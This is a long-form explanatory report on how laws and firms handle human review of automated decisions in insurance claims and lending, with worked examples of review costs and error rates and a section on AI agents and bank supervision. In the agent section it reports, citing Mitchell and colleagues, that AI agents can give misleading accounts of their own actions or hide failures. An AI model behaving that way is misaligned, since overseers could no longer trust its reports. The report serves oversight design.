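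UnitedHealth has since tried to add a defence based on the filed-rate doctrine, which generally stops courts from second-guessing prices that a regulator has approved. The patients' lawyers object in the *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that the company missed the deadline by more than a year. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gives the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for a class action and sets a trial-ready date of around 6 December 2027. Humana, another large insurer that used nH Predict, faces a similar suit.

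### California's way out

Neither lawsuit is likely to produce a general definition of a real human review, because both depend heavily on what the insurers owed their own members. California's privacy regulator has written one in its rules on automated decision-making technology, which apply to tools that replace or substantially replace human decision-making. Businesses that already use such tools for significant decisions, including those about loans, jobs, housing and health care, have until 1 January 2027 to comply.

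The rules do not apply to a tool if a person is sufficiently involved in the decision. That person must know how to interpret and use the tool's output, review and analyse it together with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis. A business that meets all three conditions does not have to warn people about the tool in advance, let them opt out or explain the tool's logic on request.

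An earlier draft also covered tools whose output was a key factor in a person's decision, but the regulator dropped that provision in 2025 after businesses strongly opposed it. The final version gives a firm a good reason to train its reviewers properly. But because the firm makes the first judgement about whether its own tool is covered, it also has a reason to describe a poor reviewer as better than they are.

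The rules will not apply to every lender or insurer. The regulator removed insurance from the list of significant decisions, and the underlying privacy act exempts personal data already covered by a federal financial privacy law. That exemption probably covers many ordinary bank loans.

### Colorado's review on request

On 14 May 2026, Colorado Governor Jared Polis signed a law replacing the state's earlier AI act, according to Mayer Brown's *Colorado Enacts New ADMT Law Replacing Colorado AI Act* (2026). From January 2027, it applies to software that "materially influences" an important decision, such as one about a loan, which means the software's output must be more than a trivial factor and must affect the outcome. A bank that has an officer make the final decision is therefore still covered if the officer relies on the software's score, whereas in California it could fall outside the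 rules.

The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* lets a consumer who receives an adverse decision ask for meaningful human review. The reviewer must be trained for the job and have authority to approve, change or override the decision. They must consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and must not "default to the system output". They also need enough information to understand the output's purpose, its main limitations, the kinds of data behind it and the principal factors that produced it.

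The act does not define "primary evidence". For a loan, it would presumably include payslips and credit file entries, which a reviewer could check against each other, but not the score that the software computed from them. This is the condition that would have helped Ruth Pickering, whose file contained another woman's car loan.

The law also weakens this right. A firm must offer the review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", another phrase the act leaves undefined. The state attorney general must adopt rules on the right by 1 January 2027, and could use them to narrow this exception. Only the attorney general can enforce the right. Until 2030, a firm that can fix a violation will generally get 60 days to do so before facing a case, unless it broke the law knowingly or repeatedly.

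The act treats insurers more leniently. It counts those subject to Colorado's separate law on algorithms and unfair discrimination as already compliant, and it exempts organisations covered by the federal health privacy law, including health insurers. Its review test would therefore not apply to a Cigna or UnitedHealth medical claim. Although the act lists claims decisions among those it covers, a driver whose insurer's software refuses a repair claim may often have no right to a human review under it either.

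### Europe's duty to prepare the overseer

The EU's AI Act classes software as high-risk if it scores people's creditworthiness, or if it assesses risk and sets prices for individuals' life and health insurance. It does not put private insurers' claims software in that category. The Act divides human oversight of high-risk systems between the company that supplies the software and the company that uses it.

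Article 14 is mainly about design. The supplier must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, to interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and to stop it. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires the bank or insurer to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

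Neither article requires a person to approve each refusal, so it may be enough to have a supervisor who watches the system's decisions and can intervene, known as a human on the loop. The Act also sets no minimum time per case and no limit on how many cases one person may oversee.

These duties were to apply from 2 August 2026. An amendment adopted that year postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems like credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. The duties will generally apply to a scoring model already in use when they begin only if its design later changes significantly. European banks therefore have more time to prepare, and those with older models may have a reason to delay replacing them.

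### Sixty seconds a case

Suppose a lender employs Leah to approve its software's refusals. She has 60 seconds for each, fifty times the reported average at Cigna, and handles 420 in a seven-hour shift. Her screen gives the score, the four main reasons and two buttons, "confirm" and "overturn". The applicant's payslips and credit file are in another system that takes 40 seconds to open. Leah has had two days of training and may overturn any refusal. Assume that each law in the comparison covers the lender.

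| Test | What her review affects | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| California | Whether the tool escapes the rules | Fails in most cases, because she has no time to analyse other relevant information |
| Colorado | Whether a customer who asks gets a proper reconsideration | Fails if she handles the request in the same way, because she sees no primary evidence |
| EU AI Act | Whether the lender has arranged adequate oversight | Uncertain, because she has training and authority but perhaps not enough support |

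California's test is the easiest to apply to Leah. She understands the score and can change the result, but 20 seconds is too short to read a credit file and weigh it against the software's reasons. If her review failed the test, the lender could still legally use its process, but it would have to notify customers about the tool and either let them opt out or, under one of the exceptions, let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision.

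In Colorado, Leah's routine approvals would not satisfy the law, because the right to a review arises after the refusal. If 5% of the 420 people refused each day asked for a review, the lender would have 21 cases. At 20 minutes each, they would take seven hours a day, so the lender would need one more employee. A lender of this size would have trouble showing that one extra salary is commercially unreasonable, though it might try if half of the people refused asked for a review.

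The European result is the hardest to predict. A regulator could say that someone with 60 seconds and a slow second screen lacks the "support" Article 26 requires. The lender could answer that Leah is only part of its oversight and that a separate team checks the refusals every week. Even if the lender won that argument, it could still have trouble under Article 22 of the GDPR, because after the SCHUFA judgment a court could decide that a score Leah almost always follows is the real decision.

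All three tests concern the conditions of a review more than its results. If Leah overturned one refusal in 420, a regulator could not tell from that number whether she was inattentive or the model was excellent. Colorado's ban on defaulting to the output has the same problem, since a good reviewer should agree with a correct output. Examiners would have to look at what Leah opened and how long she spent on it.

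### Does the reviewer excuse a bad system?

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, thinks rules like these can do harm even when legislators mean well. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green surveyed 41 policies. Some restricted fully automated decisions, others stressed that officials must keep their discretion, and others required human involvement to be meaningful.

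Green argues that people are mostly unable to catch the software's mistakes, though the policies depend on them to do so, and that the policies make flawed software easier to adopt. An agency that could not defend an inaccurate tool on its merits can promise that a person will catch the tool's errors. The supplier can say that its product only advises, and the agency can say that its staff make the decisions. Neither then has to show that the software works or that the decision was suitable for software.

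A Wisconsin criminal case illustrates the second step. Eric Loomis objected when a judge considered a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program, while sentencing him. He could not examine how the program reached the score because the company treated its method as a trade secret. In 2016 the state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores, provided that they read written warnings and did not treat the score as decisive. The judge's discretion thus helped make the score acceptable, even though neither the judge nor Loomis could check it. UnitedHealth's description of nH Predict as a guide could help its defence in a similar way.

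Under Green's proposed alternative, an agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and produce evidence that its planned form of human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could go ahead. A private insurer faces no such public approval, but its regulator could still demand the evidence.

The first step of the argument doesn't hold for all lenders. Reviewers can improve decisions when they have information the model lacks, as the suppliers with the credit-limit slider did. The second step is harder to rebut and has some experimental support. Waldman and Martin found that a human in the loop made even error-prone decisions seem more legitimate.

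Review rules also have a benefit that Green tends to understate. Cigna's patients have a case partly because their plans promised them a medical director's decision. If the plans had said that software would compare two codes and deny anything that didn't match, the 1.2-second reviews would have caused no scandal and perhaps breached nothing. A promise of human review can therefore be useful even when a firm breaks it, provided that somebody finds out, which in this case took leaked documents and former employees willing to talk.

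### The moral crumple zone

When an automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what the system did. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares this operator to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, except that blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

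An Uber self-driving test car killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg, in Arizona in 2018. Its safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if the software failed, but was looking at a phone. Federal investigators blamed the driver's inattention. They also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and for doing too little about people's well-known tendency to stop paying attention when a machine works well. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

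Vasquez was at fault, but Elish's point is that a person can be at fault and still take more than their share of the blame. The company decided how the software braked, how long the shifts were and whether a second person sat in the car, but only Vasquez was convicted.

Cigna's medical directors are a less obvious example. They are licensed senior doctors, and anyone who signs 60,000 denials in a month must know that they have not studied 60,000 cases. Each of them deserves some blame if the reports are accurate. But they did not build PxDx, choose the tests on its list or decide how many doctors to employ, and Day's account suggests what could happen to a doctor who slowed down. A denial letter names the doctor but not the executives who approved the system. The defendants in both insurance lawsuits, however, are the companies.

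The people in the loop may not feel responsible either. In their experiment with a simulated delivery drone, Faas and colleagues also asked participants how morally responsible they felt when it crashed. Participants who were left with only one possible action by the support system felt less responsible than the others, but did not hold the AI or its developer more responsible in turn. So, at least in the participants' minds, some of the responsibility that the overseer was there to take was lost.

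The participants were volunteers rating their feelings about an imaginary drone, and a doctor who could lose their licence might react differently. Still, a medical director with a queue of pre-selected denials and a "submit" button is close to having only one option. An insurer that designs the screen this way could end up with a reviewer whom outsiders blame but who never felt the decision was theirs.

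Legislators can limit how far a company passes the blame to others. In discrimination cases, a Colorado act requires courts to divide fault between the software's supplier and the firm that used it, according to what each did wrong. It also voids contract terms that make one of them cover the other's liability for its own discrimination, with an exception for suppliers whose software the customer misused. Using automated software is no defence to breaking any other law. The act does not say how to divide blame between a firm and its own reviewer, so an employer could still discipline Leah for a mistake that was almost inevitable when she had only 60 seconds.

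### What a stricter test would change

Supporters of human review can reply that Cigna's alleged practice was a bad version of it, and that stricter tests would fix the problem. Colorado's conditions do address most of what the former employees described. For example, a doctor who had to consider primary evidence could not deny 50 claims in ten seconds.

If Cigna's doctors had spent five minutes on each of the 300,000 denials, they would have needed 25,000 hours instead of 100, or roughly 75 doctors working full-time for the two months. The company probably would not have hired them. In 2014 it considered adding a test for nerve damage to the PxDx list and estimated that this would produce 17,800 more denials a year and save $2.4 million. The saving of about $135 per denial was less than the few hundred dollars it cost to process an ordinary medical denial, so under a strict review rule Cigna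 would probably have kept paying for the test.

This would have been good for patients who needed the test and a waste of money where doctors had ordered it for no good reason. Muney says PxDx saved billions of dollars, some of which would otherwise have been added to premiums. A strict standard for human review therefore works partly by making cheap denials unprofitable. Whether that is desirable depends on how many of those denials were correct, which nobody outside Cigna seems to know.

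Better conditions for reviewers would answer only part of Green's objection. Even a well-trained officer with 20 minutes and the whole file cannot tell that a model overstates the risk of every self-employed applicant by two percentage points. If a regulator asks about the model and the lender points to its excellent reviewers, the lender is still using them to deflect scrutiny from a flaw they cannot find.

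Regulators would have little trouble identifying the worst cases. Cigna sent each medical director a monthly scorecard of the PxDx cases they had cleared, and most review software records when someone opens and closes a file. An examiner who asked for those logs could find an average review time of 1.2 seconds in an afternoon, without understanding how the software works.

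## How can a product keep someone responsible without a person reviewing every case?

A lender can let software decide most cases and still answer for all of them. To do so, it must put a named person in control of the system, keep records that let staff reconstruct any decision, and let applicants appeal to someone who can change the result. Human review is still useful, but mainly for cases where the software is likely to be wrong. AI agents make it harder for the lender to answer for decisions, because an agent may take dozens of steps on one application and nobody can check them all.

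### Traffic lights in German banks

German banks already have staff look more closely at doubtful loan applications. Züger and colleagues studied how these banks decide on consumer loans of up to about €1 million. A bank's system combines the bank's own data on the applicant, such as income, spending and account history, with a credit bureau's score, usually from SCHUFA. It then shows the front-desk adviser a green light if the adviser should generally approve the loan, a red light if the adviser should reject it, and a yellow light if the system has no clear recommendation. In yellow cases, the adviser contacts a risk analyst, who considers additional criteria and decides largely independently of the system.

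The researchers reconstructed this process from published material, a roundtable with 13 experts, and 13 interviews with 19 people, ten of whom worked for lenders. The others included debt counsellors and staff of SCHUFA and the German financial supervisor, BaFin. After each round, the researchers corrected their diagram of who does what. This is good evidence of how banks organise the work and what bankers think of it, but they did not measure whether the analysts made good decisions or compare the process with full automation.

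Two of the bankers' stories involve customers whom a yellow light might not have helped. One man had accepted a severance payment that would easily cover the ten months until his pension started, but the system could not represent this and treated him as having no income. In the other, parents on parental leave applied for a home loan, and the bank processed the application by hand because an employee thought it made sense.

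If an application is recorded as "no income", nothing in that entry marks the case as uncertain. The system would probably show red, and the application would never reach an analyst unless an adviser noticed the problem. The German process therefore depends on advisers to spot cases the system gets wrong, as well as on the system to flag uncertain ones. A lender that moves its applications online and keeps only the yellow light loses the advisers' check. Züger and colleagues warn that applicants would then have to work out for themselves how to fit their circumstances into the form. One banker complained that online forms had no free-text field. Adding one, and having somebody read it, would help.

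Staff can also make exceptions for bad reasons. One adviser described colleagues in the credit department who turned down a sound customer because another firm in the same sector had once defaulted. Some employees misunderstood the system and called it AI, although managers explained that it followed fixed rules set by management. An adviser who thinks the system has learned from thousands of past borrowers may be too reluctant to overrule it.

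### When review removes more errors than it adds

Suppose Ruth Pickering's bank automates 10,000 loan decisions, and 400 of them are wrong. Reviewers correct half of the wrong decisions they see, but they also reverse 2% of the right ones. Each case takes them 12 minutes.

If reviewers check every case, they correct 200 errors but create 192 new ones by wrongly changing 2% of the 9,600 correct decisions. After 2,000 hours of work, the bank has 392 errors, eight fewer than it started with.

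Now suppose the model can rank its decisions by confidence, and the 1,500 least certain ones contain 250 of the errors. Reviewing only those takes 300 hours. The reviewers correct 125 errors and create 25, which leaves 300 errors in total.

| | No review | Review everything | Review the 1,500 least certain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors corrected | 0 | 200 | 125 |
| Errors created | 0 | 192 | 25 |
| Errors left | 400 | 392 | 300 |
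| Hours of work | 0 | 2,000 | 300 |

Having reviewers read the other 8,500 files would make the results worse. They would correct 75 of the 150 errors in those files but reverse 167 good decisions.

The same calculation works for any group of cases. For each case reviewed, the average number of errors removed is the error rate times the share of errors that reviewers correct. The average number added is the share of decisions that were right times the share of those that reviewers wrongly reverse. Review therefore reduces errors only if:

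(error rate × share corrected) > (1 − error rate) × share wrongly reversed

With these reviewers, review reduces errors only when more than about 3.8% of the decisions are wrong. The full set of decisions is just above that threshold, at 4%. The least certain cases are well above it, at nearly 17%, and the rest are below it, at 1.8%. If the bank improved its model until only 2% of decisions were wrong, reviewing everything would raise the number of errors from 200 to 296.

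Selective review works here because the model makes more errors in the cases where it is unsure. If errors were no more common in those cases than in the rest, the 1,500 selected cases would contain only 60 errors. Reviewers would correct 30 and create 29, so the bank would have spent 300 hours to reduce the total by one. A lender should therefore check, on past cases, whether errors are more common where the model is unsure.

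Having a person review the cases where the model is uncertain will always miss some errors. The other Ruth Pickering's default could easily have made the model confident that Ruth was a bad risk. A simple software check for two dates of birth in one credit file would be a better way to catch that mistake.

Reviewers' accuracy may also change when they see only difficult files. They would find an error in one file out of six instead of one in 25, which should help them stay alert. But difficult files are harder to judge, and the underwriters at the big American car lender did worse on risky and complicated loans. A bank therefore cannot assume that reviewers who catch half of the errors across all files will catch half of those in the difficult ones.

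### Reviewing only refusals

The bank could instead have people review every refusal, as several US states require for medical denials. Suppose 3,000 of its 10,000 decisions are refusals, and 240 of those are wrong. Reviewing all 3,000 takes 600 hours, corrects 120 errors and creates 55 new ones, leaving 335 errors across the 10,000 decisions. Reviewing only the uncertain cases would leave fewer errors and take half as long.

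It does catch wrongful refusals, which the bank would otherwise probably never discover. But it misses all 160 wrong approvals, including loans to fraudsters and to people who cannot afford the repayments. It also misses approvals on bad terms. If the software had offered Ruth the £8,000 at 19% interest because of the other woman's default, the bank would have counted her as approved and nobody would have read her file.

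Reviewing refusals makes more sense when a wrong refusal does much more harm than a wrong approval. Suppose a health insurer considers a wrongful denial ten times as bad as paying for an unnecessary treatment. It should then multiply the left side of the rule by ten. With equally accurate reviewers, review becomes worthwhile once more than about 0.4% of denials are wrong. Federal inspectors who sampled Medicare Advantage prior authorization denials estimated that 13% should have been approvals. Letting software approve treatment but requiring a clinician for any denial can therefore be sensible even if clinicians miss many errors.

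For loans, the weights are less obvious. If the bank wrongly refuses Ruth, she goes without a van, but if it wrongly approves someone else, they might be left with a debt they cannot repay. A bank could review all uncertain cases, plus any refusal where the applicant used the free-text field.

### A named owner

With selective review, the bank still makes 300 wrong decisions. Nobody read the file in 150 of those cases, so no reviewer can answer for them. The head of credit risk can answer for them, because that person decides whether to use the model, sets the 6% limit and chooses which cases go to a reviewer. The owner of a system also needs the power to stop it without first persuading the sales director.

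Britain's Senior Managers Regime, which began for banks in 2016, turns this kind of ownership into a personal legal duty. A bank needs a regulator's approval to appoint someone to a senior management post and must put that person's responsibilities in writing. If the bank breaks a rule in an area a manager is responsible for, the regulator can penalise the manager, but only if it shows that the manager did not take the steps someone in that position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent the breach.

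This test suits automated lending because it does not require the manager to have seen Ruth's file or predicted her refusal. A regulator would ask whether the manager had the model tested, acted when complaints rose and employed enough people to handle appeals. The manager can control all of these, so the test largely avoids Andreas Matthias's responsibility gap.

A head of credit risk who simply accepted a vendor's claim that its model was accurate could be personally fined, as the regulator fined TSB's former chief information officer over the bank's outsourced computer migration. TSB had already paid £48.65 million over the same failure, so holding an individual responsible did not excuse the bank.

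The regime has weaknesses as a model for other industries. Regulators seldom penalise individual managers under it, and the fine for the TSB executive came five years after the failure. The regime also covers only financial firms. A firm could give the title of owner to someone with no budget or authority, creating another moral crumple zone. A regulator should therefore check whether the owner has ever delayed a launch, lowered a reviewer's workload or switched something off.

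### What the owner needs to know

An owner who sees only the approval rate and the profit figures cannot explain a particular decision. For Ruth's refusal, the bank should keep the data it used, the source of each item, the model version, the 9% estimate, the reasons it sent her, the 6% limit, and the name of whoever approved that limit. It should also record what any human reviewer opened and changed.

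Engineers have proposed many tools for keeping such records. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviewed 44 studies of monitoring, audit trails and similar tools for machine-learning systems. Many described designs or prototypes, and fewer tested them in realistic use. The tools rarely connected technical records with the people accountable for the system, so a bank might be able to reproduce the 9% exactly but have no record of who chose the 6%.

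The owner also needs to know about errors in cases that nobody reads, and the only reliable way to find out is to check a random sample of those cases. Suppose an experienced underwriter re-examines 500 of the 8,500 unreviewed cases without seeing the system's answers, and spends 30 minutes on each. If the error rate is still 1.8%, the underwriter should find about nine errors, assuming the extra time is enough to catch them all. If the rate has doubled, the number should be nearer 18, enough of a difference to justify an investigation. The audit takes 250 hours, so the audit and selective review together take just over a quarter of the time needed to review everything.

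An auditor who reviews a refused loan application can only give a second opinion, because nobody knows whether the applicant would have repaid. A lender can find out by approving a small random sample of the people it would normally refuse. This is expensive and leaves some borrowers with debts they cannot manage, so the lender should keep these loans small and exclude anyone who plainly could not afford one.

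The bank also needs to check its reviewers. In the example, they should reverse about 150 of the 1,500 uncertain decisions, or 10%. An analyst who reverses 1% may be rubber-stamping, and one who reverses 40% may distrust the system on principle. Because reversal rates alone can't confirm either problem, a second analyst should recheck a sample of both the overrides and the decisions left unchanged. The bank can then estimate the share of errors its reviewers correct and the share of good decisions they wrongly reverse, both of which it needs for the rule.

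*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) suggests that reviewers may also be inattentive if their review times fall while their approval rate stays the same, or if they stop asking for more information when the stakes rise. The paper also recommends planting known errors. A bank could slip 20 invented files with mismatched dates of birth into the queue each month and count how many its analysts catch. An analyst who missed most of them might need a break, different work or more training.

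Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, and that managers could use the results to judge staff instead of supporting them. People may also adapt to the measure. For example, an analyst who knows that the bank tracks review times can leave a file open without reading it. The paper draws its proposals from earlier research and does not test them, so a bank that adopts them should check whether they work.

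Finally, the bank needs people to handle appeals. They should have the applicant's documents and the authority to change the result, and they should tell the owner why each reversed decision was wrong. If the credit bureau confused two women called Ruth Pickering, it may have merged other customers' files. The owner can have staff search for every file with conflicting dates of birth and correct the decisions based on those files, including the ones nobody appealed. Australia's Robodebt officials, by contrast, corrected only the debts that people challenged.

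Almost nobody appeals against a loan they should not have received, so random audits are the better way to find those errors.

### Scoring what not to automate

A firm can also ask whether to automate a task at all. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, 2026) proposes a scoring method for that decision. The paper comes from the AI research lab of the Spanish bank Santander and describes its settings as a research configuration, not official bank policy.

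A job has to pass five tests in order, and the first one it fails determines the result:

| Test | What it considers | Result if the job fails |
|---|---|---|
| Net benefit | Whether automation saves at least 15% | Keep the human role |
| Know-how | Experience that the firm would lose and could not write down | Keep the human role |
| Resilience | Whether the firm could cope if the system failed | Keep the human role |
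| Regulation | Legal exposure and the cost of bringing people back | AI acts, a human supervises |
| Trust | The effect on customers, reputation and staff | AI assists, a human decides |

The last four tests each produce a risk score between 0 and 1, and a job fails a test if it scores 0.70 or more. If the job passes them all, the firm takes a weighted average of the four scores. An average of 0.60 or more still leads to human supervision, because several moderate risks can add up to a serious one. Otherwise the firm can automate the job.

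The paper applies the regulation test to loan approval in the UK. The seriousness of the decision scores 1.0, the legal environment 0.913 and the cost of reversing the automation 0.4. Weighted at 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2, these scores total about 0.85, so loan approval fails the test. The AI may still carry out the decisions while a human supervises.

This result depends heavily on the example's questionable assumption that regulation requires a human in the loop. UK data protection law generally lets a lender automate a loan decision if the customer can get human intervention afterwards. Changing the answer on regulation to "no" in the paper's formula reduces the total to about 0.68, which passes. If the law did require a human in the loop, the recommended design would not comply, because a person who supervises while the AI acts is only on the loop.

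The method also leaves out how often the software and the existing staff make mistakes, so two loan models could get the same risk scores even if one wrongly refused three times as many people. A firm can count better quality towards the net benefit only if it puts a monetary value on the improvement.

Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also worry that a firm might automate a process one safe-looking step at a time. They calculate the share of a process's working time that is automated and warn the firm if it reaches 80%, unless regulation requires a human in the loop at one of the steps. Their example is a loan process with five steps of about equal length: scanning documents, checking identity, fetching the credit report, scoring the applicant and preparing the offer. The firm gets a warning if all five are automated. If regulation requires a human at the scoring step, the automated share falls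 to 80%, which would still trigger a warning, but the requirement cancels it.

That exception is too generous because it applies no matter what the human does. Leah, the invented reviewer, has 60 seconds for each refusal, and her review would cancel the warning just as a careful analyst's 20-minute review would. The paper suggests that rules on explaining adverse credit decisions could supply the legal requirement. But the American rules require accurate reasons, which software can produce without a reviewer.

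The scoring method may be more useful as a record than as a measurement. Staff who enter the same answers always get the same result, and the firm dates and signs every change to the weights. A supervisor could later find out who decided to automate a job and what they assumed. But the lab chose the weights and limits by internal agreement and has no results yet from its study of past automation decisions. It has not tested whether two analysts would answer the questions the same way. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues also recognise that a firm could adjust the settings until they justified the cheapest option.

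### When an agent takes forty steps

An AI agent is software, usually built on a language model, that plans and carries out a series of actions. At Ruth's bank, an agent might request her tax returns, read them, fetch her credit file, ask her a question by email and draft a decision. Suppose this takes 40 steps, and the agent gets each one right 99.5% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, about 18% of applications will contain at least one. Many of these mistakes will be harmless, but opening the file of a different Ruth Pickering would do harm.

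Asking a person to approve every step would not work. For 10,000 applications, the bank would need 400,000 approvals. At ten seconds each, they would take more than 1,100 hours, and nobody would have studied any application as a whole. Mitchell and colleagues call the likely result "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. They also argue that supervising automated work gradually weakens the skills a supervisor needs. An underwriter who has spent two years clicking "continue" may no longer be good at reading accounts.

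The bank can instead put the human check where the agent's work affects the customer. The agent could collect documents and draft a refusal, but the bank's software would block it from sending one. Reviewers would then judge one proposed decision rather than 40 steps, and the bank could use the same rule as before to decide which proposals they read. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits, along with automatic checks on anything that does not need judgement, such as whether the name and date of birth match on every document.

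Choosing which proposals to review is harder with an agent than with an ordinary scoring model. A score of 5.9% against a limit of 6% is obviously a close call, but an agent may explain a weak case as confidently as a strong one. The bank might send a case to a person when a document is missing, the sum is large, or two runs of the agent give different answers. It would have to test whether these signs predict errors.

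Records for an agent also have to cover more. The inputs, version and result may be enough to reproduce a scoring model's decision, but for an agent, the bank needs to know which documents the agent opened, which tools it used and what instructions it had at each step. The bank should not rely on the agent's own account, because agents can give misleading explanations of what they did or hide failures, according to Mitchell and colleagues. An auditor should compare the agent's summary with a separate log of its actions.

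Random audits and appeals need less adaptation because both start from the final decision. Ruth can tell an employee that she never had a car loan without knowing whether her refusal came from a formula or from an agent that took 40 steps. The head of credit risk is still a suitable owner, but if the agent runs overnight, someone should be able to suspend it at any hour.

### What American bank supervisors ask

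In April 2026, the US federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on managing the risks of banks' models. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), known as SR 26-2, covers statistical models and the more traditional kinds of AI, including a typical credit-scoring model. It describes it as good practice to name the people responsible for a model at each stage, from development to monitoring. It also recommends "effective challenge", which means criticism from independent experts with enough influence to get the model changed.

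A footnote in the guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving", and leaves each bank to choose suitable controls for them. Suppose Ruth's bank were American and bought a product in which a model computes the 9% and an agent collects her documents and writes the refusal. The guidance would cover the model but not the agent, although either could cause a wrong refusal.

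The guidance also excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules that have no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them, so a bank that averaged people's incomes as Robodebt did could probably argue that its method was not a model. The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it is not binding. Supervisors will not criticise a bank just for departing from it, but they can still act if poor management of a model leads to illegal or unsafe practices.

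American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* criticized the guidance for leaving bankers to sort out many concerns about AI agents themselves. The agencies had planned to ask banks how they use such systems, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency's version of the guidance. In June, Quartz (2026) reported that JPMorgan Chase, the largest US bank, was already planning to introduce agents later in the year that could work for hours without human intervention. The agencies had left agents out of the guidance, but by September state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction, according to Pape (2026) in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system*.

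In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a separate framework, aimed mainly at generative and agentic systems. The OCC suggests that controls should become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. For example, a basic rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff write drafts. On that approach, an agent that can refuse loans needs much closer control than one that summarises meetings.

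The framework treats a human in the loop and a human on the loop as alternatives. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that the choice can depend on the consequences of an action, whether the bank can reverse it, how independently the system works and how many cases it handles. A person on the loop needs a "practical ability to intervene", so a supervisor who could see an agent's mistakes only after the letters had gone out would not qualify. The framework also suggests that banks name an accountable executive and an owner for each use of AI, keep a list of their systems, and test how they would suspend one and carry on without it.

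These suggestions resemble the Financial Stability Board's advice on highly autonomous agents. The umbrella group for state bank supervisors has also published questions, document lists and risk levels that examiners may use when inspecting a bank's AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, so these questions could reach many small lenders that SR 26-2 was not mainly written for.

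The OCC's framework creates no new requirements for banks, but an examiner can ask who owns the agent that refused Ruth, when that person last tested the switch that stops it, and how many of its decisions anyone has audited. If the bank can't answer, the examiner may treat this as a sign of poor risk management. US agencies can penalise individual bankers for illegal or unsafe conduct, but the framework does not give any executive a personal legal duty for an AI system, which the British regime can do.
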